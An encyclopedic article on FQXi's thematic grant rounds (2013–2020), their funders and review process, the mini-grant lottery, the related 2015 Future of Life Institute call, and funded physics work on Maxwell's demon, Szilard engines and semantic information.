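# FQXi's grant programs on information, observers, agency and consciousness

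## The grant rounds and who paid for them

The Foundational Questions Institute, or FQXi (now written FQxI), is a private organization that funds research on basic questions in physics, cosmology and neighboring fields. The cosmologists Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, set it up in 2005 and 2006. Tegmark announced it in October 2005 at a John Templeton Foundation symposium in Berkeley, as Schwarzschild reported in *Foundational Questions Institute* (2005). The foundation, created by the investor John Templeton, promotes dialogue between science and religion. It also gave FQXi its founding gift of $6.2 million, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Separation of Church and Science*. FQXi became a legal entity in February 2006 and opened its first call for proposals the same month.

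Aguirre explained FQXi's purpose that March in *The Foundational Questions Institute (Anthony Aguirre)*, a guest post on a blog that the physicist Sean Carroll wrote with several colleagues. FQXi would fund research that was both "foundational" and "unconventional." Foundational research could have broad implications for how people understand the deep or ultimate nature of reality. Unconventional research was rigorous, but too speculative, risky or far from the mainstream to find money elsewhere. National agencies preferred proven methods with good odds of steady progress, and Aguirre acknowledged that this policy produces a great deal of excellent science. But he wrote that it also neglects some very interesting questions, and that many researchers care about those questions more than they let on.

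### Seven rounds, 2013–2020

FQXi gives out most of its money in rounds. It publishes a call for proposals for each round, and researchers and science communicators anywhere may apply. It now calls these awards Zenith Grants, and used to call them large grants. (Mini-grants of up to $15,000 go to its own members.) The first two rounds, in 2006 and 2008, covered all of physics and cosmology, and the third, in 2010, was about the nature of time. Seven more followed between 2013 and 2020. FQXi's *Zenith Grants* lists 145 grants from those seven rounds, worth $19.2 million in total.

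| Round | Year | Grants | Total | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of Information | 2013 | 37 | $3,003,483 | John Templeton Foundation |
| The Physics of What Happens | 2015 | 22 | $2,000,075 | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| Physics of the Observer | 2016 | 22 | $1,888,815 | Probably the John Templeton Foundation |
| Agency in the Physical World | 2018 | 24 | $2,001,853 | Fetzer Franklin Fund |
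| Intelligence in the Physical World | 2019 | 14 | $1,480,154 | Fetzer Franklin Fund |
| Information as Fuel | 2019 | 6 | $6,991,946 | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| Consciousness in the Physical World | 2020 | 20 | $1,799,874 | Fetzer Franklin Fund |

Sources differ on the number of grants in 2019. In *2019 Intelligence in the Physical World* (2019), the Fetzer Franklin Fund announced nine winning projects sharing $1.5 million. FQXi's fourteen grants add up to the same amount, so fourteen is almost certainly the right number. The Information as Fuel list may be missing one grant, because FQXi has an awardee page, under the name Fedorov, for a quantum-clock project that is not on the list.

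Information as Fuel accounts for more than a third of the money. In the other six rounds the average grant was about $88,000, which might pay a postdoctoral researcher for a year or a little longer. Some of it went to outreach. The largest award of the Observer round, $150,000, went to WGBH, the Boston broadcaster behind the television program *NOVA*, for a series called *What the Physics?!*

### Information, observers and agents

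Three words recur through these rounds, and part of what FQXi paid for was an attempt to pin them down.

*Information* has a standard technical meaning, which the engineer Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If a system can be in any of several states, each with a probability p, the uncertainty about its state is H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin under a cup carries one bit of uncertainty, and whoever lifts the cup gains one bit of information. Shannon's measure does not depend on what a message means or whether it is useful to the recipient. In its 2013 call, FQXi asked whether information can exist without any material substance, and whether matter can exist without information. It did not build Shannon's definition, or any other, into the call.

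An *observer* is anything that acquires information about a system outside itself. The physicist David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute described this as the common usage across cognitive science, artificial intelligence and physics in the summary of a 2016 project, *Observers as self-maintaining non-equilibrium systems*. Under this definition, a thermometer is an observer. Grantees disagreed about, among other things, whether physics needs a richer definition that requires an observer to have a memory or a point of view, or to be a person.

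An *agent* acts as well as observes. The journalist Nicola Jones used a broad definition in *The Quantum Agent*, which she wrote for FQXi. It appeared in 2020, while the Agency projects were under way. She required only that an agent observe something, process the information and act on it, so even a single logic gate in a computer is an agent. By this definition, a thermostat is an agent, while a thermometer is only an observer. Many writers require more, usually that the system act toward some goal. Both the weaker and stronger senses appear among the funded projects.

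### From information to consciousness

The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit reproduced the main questions of the 2013 call in his blog post *Templeton Funds Physics of Information*. Besides the one about matter, FQXi asked how nature processes information, whether there are limits to how much it can process, how quantum information differs from classical information, and what this might reveal about black holes and the origin of the universe. The reasoning, according to the John Templeton Foundation's record of the grant, was that research on physics and information had grown very fast, mostly toward applications, and that it was often unclear whether researchers were talking about the same thing. Most of the 37 winners worked on quantum theory or gravity. A few had already moved toward living things. Woodrow Shew of the University of Arkansas, for instance, received $106,873 to study physical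 limits on mental information capacity.

The next call, for *The Physics of What Happens*, asked applicants to connect the two basic theories of physics to the events that people experience in everyday life, which happen irreversibly. FQXi (2015) pointed out that neither theory contains such events. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, an "event" is only a location in space and time, and nothing need happen there. In quantum mechanics, a measurement with a definite result looks like an event, but physicists disagree about what a measurement is. Between measurements, the theory describes a wavefunction, which physicists use to calculate the probabilities of results. The wavefunction changes smoothly, with no step at which one thing happens and another does not. To find events in either theory, a physicist has to bring in a laboratory or some other large-scale observer from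 outside.

That left the observer unexplained, and the 2016 round focused on the observer directly. In an article that the John Templeton Foundation published about the program, Aguirre said physicists had often kept the subject out of sight because they believed this was more rigorous. In some problems, though, it matters what the observer is and how much of the observer belongs inside the system under study. The article draws on John Wheeler, the American physicist who suggested that we live "in a participatory universe", where what exists depends partly on what someone has observed. The awardee list shows the continuity between the two rounds. Samir Mathur of Ohio State University won $59,106 in 2015 for "What is an event?" and $47,606 in 2016 for "What is an observer?"

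The 2018 round turned to agency, because animals and machines don't just record information but gather it in order to use it. The physicist Sebastian Deffner, one of the grantees, told Jones that the puzzle was whether there is "some underlying physical reason why agents tend to look classical", that is, why the things we credit with agency belong to the everyday world of definite facts rather than the quantum world of coexisting possibilities. Jones said the 24 projects had a common theme, which was how quantum measurement might give rise to agency and perhaps, as a bonus, to conscious minds. The Agency call also added neuroscience to the fields FQXi had listed in 2015, which included cosmology, philosophy of physics, biophysics and computer science. TRDF, the research foundation of the Technion, a university in Israel, has a copy of the call in *The Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi)*.

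The Intelligence round followed in 2019, with about $1.5 million for projects of up to two years, according to the notice in Harvard's *Foundational Questions Institute*. That July FQXi held an invitation-only conference in Tuscany, *Mind Matters*, on how agency, intelligence and consciousness relate to the world that physics describes. FQXi asked, among other things, how biological intelligence came to be able to comprehend the physical world at all. The last round in the series, Consciousness, came in 2020. Its twenty projects varied widely, and the researchers included quantum theorists, people who record brain activity and a team studying human babies.

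Information as Fuel differed from the programs in this sequence because it was a program of experiments and its grants were more than ten times the usual size. Information helps to control the fuel in a steam engine, but at the scale of single atoms it can act as a fuel itself. The physicist Leo Szilard gave the simplest case in 1929, with one molecule in a box at temperature T and a partition down the middle. Someone who knows which side the molecule is on can let it push the partition toward the empty side and lift a small weight. That one bit of knowledge can yield at most kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. FQXi wanted experiments that track the heat and the information in such a system separately and simultaneously, and it offered $500,000 to $2.5 million over three years, as TRDF's *Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi)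 – Information as Fuel* reported.

The seven themes overlap. The physicist Wojciech Zurek has spent decades on quantum Darwinism, a theory in which the facts that everyone can agree on are those that leave many copies of themselves in the environment. He won grants totaling $387,000 for "Physics of Information and Quantum Darwinism" in 2013, work on events and irreversibility in 2015, "Quantum Darwinism and Agents" in 2018 and "Conscious of a Classical World in a Quantum Universe" in 2020. Judging by the titles, one line of research could fit most of the themes with a change of vocabulary. This is probably partly because the questions are connected, as FQXi supposed, and partly because the themes were loose enough to admit whatever good work was already under way in quantum foundations.

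### How the money traveled

The money for a typical FQXi grant goes from a foundation, through a public charity, to a university. FQXi has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which means that the charity owns the money and makes the payments, while FQXi recommends who should receive them. For Physics of Information, FQXi wrote the call, organized the review and picked the winners, and the donor-advised fund checked the recipients, paid them and handled the financial reports. The Fetzer Franklin Fund described the same arrangement for the Intelligence round. FQXi pays some other grants directly. According to FQXi, the recipient is always a nonprofit, usually an academic one. A scientist without a suitable university post can apply through a host such as Theiss Research, the nonprofit under whose name Zurek's later grants appear.

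The foundations had somewhat different interests. The John Templeton Foundation's records for Physics of Information keep the wording of FQXi's own application ("our proposed Large and Mini Grants"), which suggests that FQXi brought the theme to the foundation. FQXi offered a shared understanding of the kinds of information and a possible revolution in "humanity's perspectives of reality". A second John Templeton Foundation record on the same theme adds a conference and public outreach to the grants. The evidence that the foundation also paid for the Observer round is thinner. Its article refers to "the funds" that FQXi was distributing without naming their source, but a foundation seldom runs a feature on a program midway through unless it is paying for it.

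John Templeton also founded the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a separate body that files its FQXi grants under "Big Questions". The stated aim in the foundation's *The Physics of What Happens* was to draw attention to events and to support researchers "in the face of eroding support from public sources". The foundation's second grant was much larger, at $9 million over the four years from December 2018, according to its *Information as Fuel Grant Program*. That is about $2 million more than the total of the six listed awards, and the plan also included a major conference and outreach. Besides small engines, the foundation was interested in how "real" information is, how observers obtain it, how agents use it, and how it relates to subjective states such as understanding.

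The third donor, the Fetzer Franklin Fund, belongs to the John E. Fetzer Memorial Trust. Its partnership with FQXi covered agency, intelligence and consciousness, and the two jointly announced the last of the three calls in *Consciousness in the Physical World (Request for Proposals) is open!* FQXi's turn from physics toward mind coincided with the arrival of a donor who wanted to fund research on mind, though the 2015 and 2016 rounds had already been moving that way. The record contains no evidence that Fetzer chose any project. But a donor who funds a named theme, as the Templeton bodies also did, has some influence on the research before any panel meets.

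### The argument over Templeton money

The first critics worried that the money would serve religion. In spring 2006, Woit wrote in *The Templeton Foundation* that a "staggering" number of organizations were using Templeton money to bring science and religion together, and that FQXi was the newest. Carroll had already turned down Templeton money and did not apply to FQXi because of its connection to Templeton.

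Tegmark and Aguirre replied that donors had no say over individual proposals. The two founders made the decisions, with advice from review panels and a scientific advisory panel. Aguirre said that the gift came "without strings attached", except that the grants had to be consistent with FQXi's charter, and that the foundation was urging FQXi to find other donors. He acknowledged that the foundation was interested in the results. The charter mentioned theology and religious belief among the areas that answers to foundational questions might inform.

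When FQXi announced its first thirty grants in July 2006, both critics looked for religion in them and found none. Woit (2006), in *Templeton Funding for Physics Research*, said that FQXi seemed to have kept "the Templeton religious agenda at bay". Woit was disappointed by the science, because too many grants went to string theory and multiverse research, which already got plenty of attention, and almost none went to the Standard Model of particle physics. Carroll, in *Foundational Questioners Announced*, called it "a very good list" and thought that nearly all the projects could have won money from government agencies, though perhaps with more difficulty. FQXi exists to support work that agencies will not fund, so this was faint praise. One of the winners, the cosmologist Richard Easther, replied in the comments that FQXi had wanted well-thought-out projects that could become well-posed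 calculations, so some overlap with existing work was inevitable. The money would pay for students and postdocs, and for papers that Easther's group would not otherwise have written.

Carroll's remaining objection was an "extremely mild" worry that good publicity for FQXi would also help Templeton's larger purpose. FQXi's independence does not answer this worry, and the press gave some grounds for it. Physics Today's *Templeton Foundation awards grants for speculative physics* (2006), summarizing a *Boston Globe* report, described an effort to fund physics "with potential theological implications", which is probably not how the grantees would have put it. Aguirre had more or less conceded the point in March, writing that if the research reflected well on the foundation, the foundation deserved it. People who think, as Carroll does, that science and religion cannot be reconciled will object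 to that benefit even if every grant is excellent, though others will see little to complain of.

Carroll set out a fuller position in *On Templeton* (2013). Carroll saw little hard evidence that the foundation influenced the people it paid, and did not regard taking its money as unethical. But Carroll objected that respectable scientists who took it lent their respectability to the idea that science and religion are two paths to the same truth. Carroll would therefore accept nothing directly from the foundation, but would work with worthwhile organizations that did, naming FQXi as one, since the money would by then be "appropriately laundered, if you will".

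Two FQXi grants followed, $60,044 in 2015 for "What Happens Inside the Quantum State?" and $60,203 in 2018 for a project on why agents remember the past and affect the future. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the 2015 round, so that grant tested the rule. In 2013 Carroll had spoken of attending conferences and submitting articles, and a research grant goes further than either, although the money is still second-hand. The 2018 grant raises no such difficulty, because Fetzer paid for that round, and Carroll had written in 2006 that he might apply one day if FQXi found other sources of funding.

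### Since 2020

The Consciousness round is the last on FQXi's list and has the status "Closed". FQXi says in *Achievements* that it has run ten major rounds and 28 rounds of mini-grants since 2006 and has awarded $29 million. In 2026 it was "currently raising funds" for future rounds of both kinds, according to *Programs*. It still publishes online articles and runs competitions, and research it helped fund is still coming out. *About Us* reports one such result from March 2026, in which physicists using XENONnT, a detector for very rare events, tightened the limits on theories in which the wavefunction physically collapses.

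## How applications are chosen

FQXi awards its large grants through a two-stage peer review. In the Consciousness round, applicants had until February 12, 2020, to submit a summary of 300 to 500 words explaining why their project was topical, foundational and unconventional. They also submitted a draft budget, described in at most 200 words, and a CV for each lead researcher. A panel assembled by FQXi screened these short applications. Applicants who passed the screening could submit a full proposal around March, and might receive advice on how to improve it.

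In its notice of the call, the Fetzer Franklin Fund warned that a project could still be rejected at full review even if staff at FQXi or Fetzer had been positive about it. The same warning in 2013 mentioned only FQXi. Fetzer's staff probably expected some contact with applicants.

A full proposal takes much more work than a short one. Mladiinfo's *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information*, a copy of the 2013 call on a website that advertises grants, lists that year's requirements. Applicants described the research in up to 15 single-spaced pages and wrote two 200-word summaries, one for specialists and one for lay readers. They also supplied a detailed budget, a list of the team's other funding and the names of three possible referees. Past winners had to explain in 250 words how they had used their earlier grants. According to FQXi's *FAQs*, full proposals go through the same process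 as the short ones, but in more detail and with more reviewers.

FQXi then recommends the winners to its donor-advised fund. Legal checks on recipients outside the United States can take a long time. In 2013 the first deadline was in mid-January and the grants began on September 1, about seven and a half months later.

*IQC researchers awarded FQXi grant* (2013) reports that FQXi received 211 initial applications that year and funded 37, about 17.5% of them. The Institute for Quantum Computing in Canada, where one of the winning teams worked, published the announcement.

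### Relevance and impact

Reviewers judge a proposal's relevance and impact. To be relevant, a proposal must first be topical, meaning it fits the theme of the round.

The research must also be foundational. FQXi's own example is that research on the nature of time qualifies and research on miniaturizing timers does not. A harder case came up in 2006, when a reader of Aguirre's guest post asked about the physicist Kenneth Wilson. Wilson's long technical calculations led to the renormalization group, a method for working out how a physical system's behavior changes with the scale at which it is viewed, and they changed how physicists think. Aguirre replied that FQXi would have been pleased to fund Wilson, but that reviewers might have had trouble telling his work from a purely technical advance, which would interest FQXi much less. To apply the test, reviewers have to predict how research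 will change people's thinking before it has produced a result.

Finally, the research must be unconventional. FQXi says that its grants should "fill a gap, not a shortfall" in ordinary funding, meaning that they should support kinds of projects that agencies would not pay for at all, rather than projects that agencies like but lack the money to fund. A good candidate for an FQXi grant should therefore generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the Department of Energy, and vice versa. FQXi reconsiders what counts as unconventional at the start of each round, because speculative topics can become respectable quite quickly. In 2006 another reader was "a bit disturbed" to find the arrow of time and the calculation of probabilities in a multiverse among FQXi's examples, because the reader thought nearly everyone would call them mainstream. Aguirre admitted that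 the reader might be right, but said that the topics had been very unconventional a few years earlier.

Impact means "expected scientific impact per dollar". FQXi wants a high product of the likelihood of success and the importance of the result. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of a result worth 50 units of scientific value, and another has a 90% chance of a result worth 5. The expected values are 5 and 4.5, so the first project is slightly better if the costs are equal, but worse if it costs twice as much. FQXi doesn't ask for figures like these in its calls, and nobody could supply them with much confidence. It also considers feasibility and the team's qualifications, which tend to favor safer projects and established people.

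Dividing expected value by cost favors small budgets. A $50,000 project ranks above a $150,000 project if it has more than a third of the larger project's expected value. FQXi also limits overhead, the share that a university takes for buildings and administration, to 15% of a project's direct costs. At least $100,000 of a $115,000 grant therefore has to go to the project.

FQXi normally recommends paying for only 15% to 40% of a scientist's time, alongside their usual research, because unconventional work may count against someone up for promotion or tenure. One of Aguirre's readers doubted that this would help, because losing 40% of their output to a failed project might still end a young physicist's career. Aguirre answered that full funding wouldn't remove that risk either, and that winning a competitive grant is itself good for a career. A graduate student in the same discussion thought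 the main obstacle was fear of being denied tenure, and would not have done such work before tenure for any amount of money. I think the student's point is stronger, since a part-time grant is most useful to someone who already has a secure job.

### The mini-grant lottery

FQXi gives out its mini-grants by lottery. Members can ask for $1,000 to $15,000 for a trip, a workshop or a small project. According to its *Fulcrum Grants*, FQXi first checks that the applicant is a member, that the application follows the guidelines and that the project "isn't significantly flawed in some way". Applications that pass enter what FQXi calls a quantum lottery, presumably because a quantum device supplies the random numbers.

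FQXi draws entries at random, with each entry's chance proportional to 1/(C + P/2), where C is the amount requested and P is the total of the applicant's past mini-grants. It funds entries in the order drawn until the money runs out. If the next request would go well over the budget, FQXi stops and saves the rest for the next round.

Suppose three members enter, and FQXi has $15,000 to spend. In that case it can fund exactly two of them, whichever two come up.

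| Request (C) | Past winnings (P) | C + P/2 | Chance on first draw | Expected winnings on first draw | Chance of a grant overall | Expected winnings overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | 50% | $2,500 | 83% | $4,167 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | 25% | $2,500 | 58% | $5,833 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 25% | $1,250 | 58% | $2,917 |

On the first draw, the two newcomers have the same expected winnings, because doubling a request halves its chance of being drawn. The past winner can expect half as much. As FQXi keeps drawing, the newcomer with the larger request can expect to win more than the other. If there is enough money for everyone, all the applicants get what they asked for. The formula therefore discourages large requests only when money is scarce.

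Past winnings count at half weight and never expire. Catalina Curceanu, a physicist at the Frascati laboratory in Italy, won seven mini-grants worth a total of $20,600 between 2017 and 2021. If Curceanu requested another $3,000, the application would be less than a quarter as likely to be picked on the first draw as a newcomer's request for the same amount.

FQXi has made mini-grants since 2007, but it does not say when the lottery began or how it chose recipients before then. It says it uses the streamlined process to keep administrative costs down. Peer review is expensive for grants this small. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* cites an estimate that applications to Australia's medical research council cost $14,000 per grant, nearly as much as the largest mini-grant.

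### What research on lotteries suggests

Other funders use lotteries for larger sums, usually after more review. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has run a partial lottery since 2017 (Research Professional News, *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*). A panel rejects the weaker proposals and awards half the money to the best ones, and the foundation draws the other winners at random from those that remain. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for two of FQXi's rounds, tried a lottery in its own program on consciousness. Potgeiter and Cooper (2022), in *Why We Decided to Pick $2.5 Million of Grants*, said the foundation wanted to make outcomes fairer and become less averse to risk.

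Applicants seem to accept random selection. New Zealand's Health Research Council draws lots among proposals that most reviewers consider both potentially transformative and viable. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* reports that 63% of the applicants surveyed found random selection acceptable and 25% did not. Support was higher among those who had won. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes interviews with winners of another program that draws lots. Many of them argued that ordinary peer review also contains hidden randomness, because small differences between reviewers can decide a close contest. Their approval is weak evidence because they had won, but that doesn't weaken their argument.

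The main objection is that a lottery often comes too late to prevent bias. In a 2020 paper, Carole Lee, Sheridan Grant and Elena Erosheva argued that if reviewers first sort the applications, their biases have already affected who gets into the draw. The philosopher Jamie Shaw, who thinks lotteries can make access to funds fairer, discusses their paper. Lambros Roumbanis, a researcher in Stockholm, adds that a partial lottery does not save the enormous amount of time people spend on competitions.

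FQXi's lottery saves time because staff check projects for serious flaws but do not rank them. Only members can enter, so most of the selection happens when people become members, and the objection about bias still applies at that stage. Existing members nominate new ones, although FQXi also accepts self-nominations and particularly invites them from underrepresented groups.

### Small grants on mind and AI

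Several mini-grants went to projects on minds and machines. In 2020 the physicist Christopher Fuchs received $7,590 to test whether an artificial agent can learn the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of measurement results in quantum mechanics. Fuchs is a founder of QBism, an interpretation that treats these probabilities as an agent's personal degrees of belief, so how an agent might come to use the rule matters to the theory. Masahiro Hotta of Tohoku University received $5,750 for "Quantum AI Detectors" in 2019, and Paul Davies of Arizona State University received $12,000 for "What is a thought?" in 2020. In 2022 Moshe Shay Ben-Haim received $1,955 to use machine learning to sort data on conscious and unconscious learning.

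A mini-grant, which is available only to members, can also lead to a large grant. Ian Durham of Saint Anselm College won $4,686 in 2018 for a workshop on formal approaches to the mind–body problem. The next year, he and three colleagues won a large grant of $48,522 for a series of conferences on the same subject. One of them, Johannes Kleiner, later wrote in a testimonial for FQXi that their field, which they call mathematical consciousness science, "would not even exist" without its support. Kleiner benefited from the funding, but the sequence of awards is consistent with his account.

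The latest mini-grants on FQXi's list are from 2023, when five members shared $39,706.

### Insiders judging outsiders

FQXi asks established experts to find work that established institutions overlook. In 2006, one of Aguirre's readers argued that this was hopeless because reviewers owe their training and jobs to the current system of physics, and so have no basis for judging a proposal that rejects its foundations. Aguirre agreed that it would be extremely hard to tell a brilliant researcher working completely outside the establishment and its methods from one whose work was worthless, and wrote, "I don't really know of a solution to this."

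FQXi's later answer is that some conservatism is justified. Any new foundation for physics has to reproduce the successes of the present one, and reviewers can check whether a proposal could do that. This helps them reject bad ideas more than it helps them recognize good ones. FQXi has funded people without ordinary university careers if they have the training. A. Garrett Lisi, a physicist with a doctorate but no university post, won $77,280 in 2006 and $77,222 in 2008. The 2008 grant was for "E8 Theory", an attempt to fit all the known particles and forces into one mathematical structure.

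Opinions differ on how unconventional the typical winner is. Carroll judged that agencies could have funded nearly all of the first thirty projects, which suggests that the first panel did not apply FQXi's own test very strictly. The physicist Joshua Deutsch takes the opposite view in FQXi's *Testimonials*. He praises FQXi's emphasis on originality and says its approach is far more likely than the NSF's to produce real advances, but he sits on FQXi's Scientific Advisory Council. Tracking the applications FQXi rejected would provide better evidence, by showing how many were funded elsewhere and what became of the rest.

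The list of winners gives some indication of how often FQXi returned to the same people. Between 2006 and 2020, four researchers each won or shared five large grants:

- Wojciech Zurek, in 2008, 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2020
- Raphael Bousso, in 2008, 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2016
- John Barrow, in 2010, 2013, 2015, 2016 and 2018
- Caslav Brukner, in 2008, 2010, 2013, 2018 and 2020

Repeat winners also became more common. Teams that included an earlier winner received 9 of the 37 grants in the 2013 round and 12 of the 20 in the 2020 round. Five of the other eight teams in 2020 were studying brains or behavior, so the new theme did bring in new people, mostly from outside physics.

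These counts don't prove favoritism, because the pool of past winners grows with every round and research on the foundations of physics is a small field. There are no figures for how many past winners applied and lost. If they made up 60% of the applicants in 2020, they had no advantage. Giving one person five grants may even be what FQXi should hope for, if agencies really won't fund the work. Still, by 2020 most of the grants were going to teams that included someone FQXi had funded before, which is quite different from discovering unknown talent.

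Reviewers' names are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many were past winners. At least nine members of the current advisory council, including Carroll, have won large grants, according to FQXi's *Our Team*. The council advises on FQXi's programs, but its current membership is weak evidence of who judged a particular round.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call

Tegmark and Aguirre also helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In January 2015 it opened a competition for research on keeping artificial intelligence safe and beneficial, with money from Elon Musk. Much of the call's text came from FQXi.

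The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) lists the same eight factors for judging impact as FQXi's call of two years earlier, in the same order and mostly in the same words. It also repeats the sentence about good candidates for these grants being poor candidates for NSF funding, but replaces the Department of Energy with the military research agency DARPA and corporate research. Both calls have a 300-to-500-word summary, a 15-page proposal, three referees and a 15% limit on overhead. FLI mistakenly told applicants that reviewers would use the criteria in "Section III", where they were in FQXi's call, although FLI's own criteria were in Section II.

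FLI changed the tests of relevance by dropping "foundational" and requiring projects to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. It still sought work that other funders might neglect, but added long-term and noncommercial research to that category. Its project grants were larger, at roughly $100,000 to $500,000.

There is a better account of how these rules worked at FLI than at FQXi because another funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, watched FLI's process closely. It read the applications, attended the final panel meeting and added $1,186,000 so that more projects could be funded. Its write-up, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), reports that FLI funded 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants, or about 12%. Open Philanthropy was impressed by the panel and thought it made good decisions, without unduly favoring either mainstream academics or people already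 in AI safety. It also thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, much as Carroll had said about FQXi's first round.

FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants said they were considering withdrawing because the grants were too small to justify the work of applying, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have contributed to these withdrawals and might partly explain why deep learning was underrepresented among the winners. Other applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate the overhead limit with their universities.

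## Funded work on information, energy and agents

### Maxwell's demon and the cost of a bit

Several FQXi grantees asked, in different forms, how much energy a physical system needs to know something and act on it. The question goes back to 1867, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now known as Maxwell's demon, guarding a door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one chamber heats up and the other cools down, although the demon has done no work on the gas. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which heat does not pass from cold to hot without some other change taking place.

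Szilard's one-molecule engine replaced Maxwell's demon with machinery. As Still and Daimer (2021) point out in *Partially Observable Szilárd Engines*, the observer in this engine only has to record which side the molecule is on and use that record to decide which way the moving partition pulls the weight, so a switch and some pulleys can do its work.

When the engine's one-molecule gas slowly expands from volume V₁ to V₂, it does kT ln(V₂/V₁) of work, which is kT ln 2 if the partition starts in the middle. If the partition starts a quarter of the way along, the molecule is in the smaller part a quarter of the time and yields kT ln 4. Otherwise it yields kT ln(4/3), so the average is 0.56 kT. By Shannon's formula, the observer's initial uncertainty about which part the molecule was in is 0.81 bits, and 0.81 × ln 2 is also 0.56. The engine yields an average of kT ln 2 of work per bit wherever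 the partition starts.

Keeping the record also takes energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which equals the most work the bit can yield. A demon that runs for long enough has to reuse its memory, and the energy needed to clear it cancels the gain. Physicists have argued about whether this energy is needed to erase the record or to make it. Still and Daimer treated the memory as a second one-molecule box and found that the total is the same either way. Changing the relative sizes of the memory's two compartments can shift the whole energy requirement from one step to the other. At a single temperature, Szilard's engine can at best produce as much work as its memory uses.

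### Information that a system needs to survive

Landauer's limit is the same for every bit, whether the bit records the location of food or the shape of a cloud, but bits can differ in their value to the system that holds them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) proposed a way to measure this value in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They acknowledge support from a grant in the 2016 Observer round. They define semantic, or meaningful, information as the information about its surroundings that a system needs to continue existing.

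To apply the definition, a researcher chooses a system, its surroundings and a period of time, and works out how well the system survives. The researcher then scrambles only the initial correlations between the system and its surroundings, and repeats the calculation. The difference between the two results is the value of the information. Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year. But a bird that has hidden its food for the winter may well starve after being moved to another forest, because its memories no longer match the hiding places.

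Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure survival by entropy. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if its entropy is high, it has probably died. FQXi's summary of the grant describes an earlier plan to measure how well an observer delays reaching thermodynamic equilibrium. The paper uses entropy instead, partly because a system in contact with several heat sources may have no equilibrium to measure from.

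Their worked example has five places in a row. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and an agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. That knowledge is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the far left (probability 1/5), at the far right (1/5) or within reach (3/5). Shannon's formula gives 1.37 bits for this, so about 59% of what the agent knows is meaningful.

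After five time steps, an agent with fully scrambled information has 22.1 bits more entropy than one with correct information. That difference is about 9.5 times the 2.32 bits of information the correctly informed agent started with, so the benefit of the information is much greater than the minimum energy needed to acquire it. The ratio is far larger for real food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine an agent that has time to check only one of two places for a hamburger containing a million joules. Knowing the right place gains the agent half a million joules on average, and acquiring that one bit takes a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

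The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better with scrambled senses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert see this as an advantage of their theory, because philosophers generally want an account of meaning to allow for error. They also suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it qualifies as an agent. In principle, a researcher could then find agents by searching for the boundaries and timescales that maximize semantic information, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert left that for later work.

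For now, the researcher makes those choices, and the answer depends on them. Low entropy is also a crude test of survival, since a person who turned into a rhinoceros would pass it. The definition also counts knowledge that doesn't affect a person's survival as meaningless, which is odd for a theory of meaning but matters less if the aim is to distinguish bacteria from rocks.

### The heat cost of useless memory

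The agent in the example carries 0.95 bits it does not need. Susanne Still of the University of Hawaii at Mānoa, who won FQXi grants in 2013 and 2018, worked out how much energy such bits waste in an engine like Szilard's. The result appears in *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations* (Still 2017), which a journal published in 2020 as *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of memory*. The 2017 version lists no funder.

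Let I_mem be all the information the engine's memory holds about the molecule, and I_rel the part that helps extract work, both measured in nats (one bit is ln 2 nats). Making the memory takes at least kT × I_mem of work, and the engine can recover at most kT × I_rel. Each cycle therefore loses at least kT(I_mem − I_rel) as heat. Some time passes between the measurement and the work extraction, so the useful information is always about the future, and the energy used to store information that does not help the engine predict is lost as heat.

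Still's example is an observer that records the molecule's position more finely than the engine needs. With the partition in the middle, the minimum losses are:

| Position recorded to the nearest | Memory (bits) | Useful part (bits) | Minimum heat lost per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.64 kT |
| Quarter | 2 | 1 | 0.69 kT |
| Fifth | 2.32 | 0.80 | 1.05 kT |

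Thirds are worse than halves because the memory takes more energy and, a third of the time, shows only that the molecule is in the middle, which doesn't help decide where to push.

An observer that remembers nothing also wastes nothing, so the result alone does not show why memory would be useful to an engine. Memory can be useful if the engine makes it at temperature T and extracts work at a higher temperature T′. The net work is then at most kT′ × I_rel − kT × I_mem, so some memories allow more work than others. Still showed that choosing the memory to maximize this quantity leads to the information bottleneck, a method used in machine learning that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek had already introduced for compressing data. She suggests that starting from physical limits explains why such methods work and may lead to better ones.

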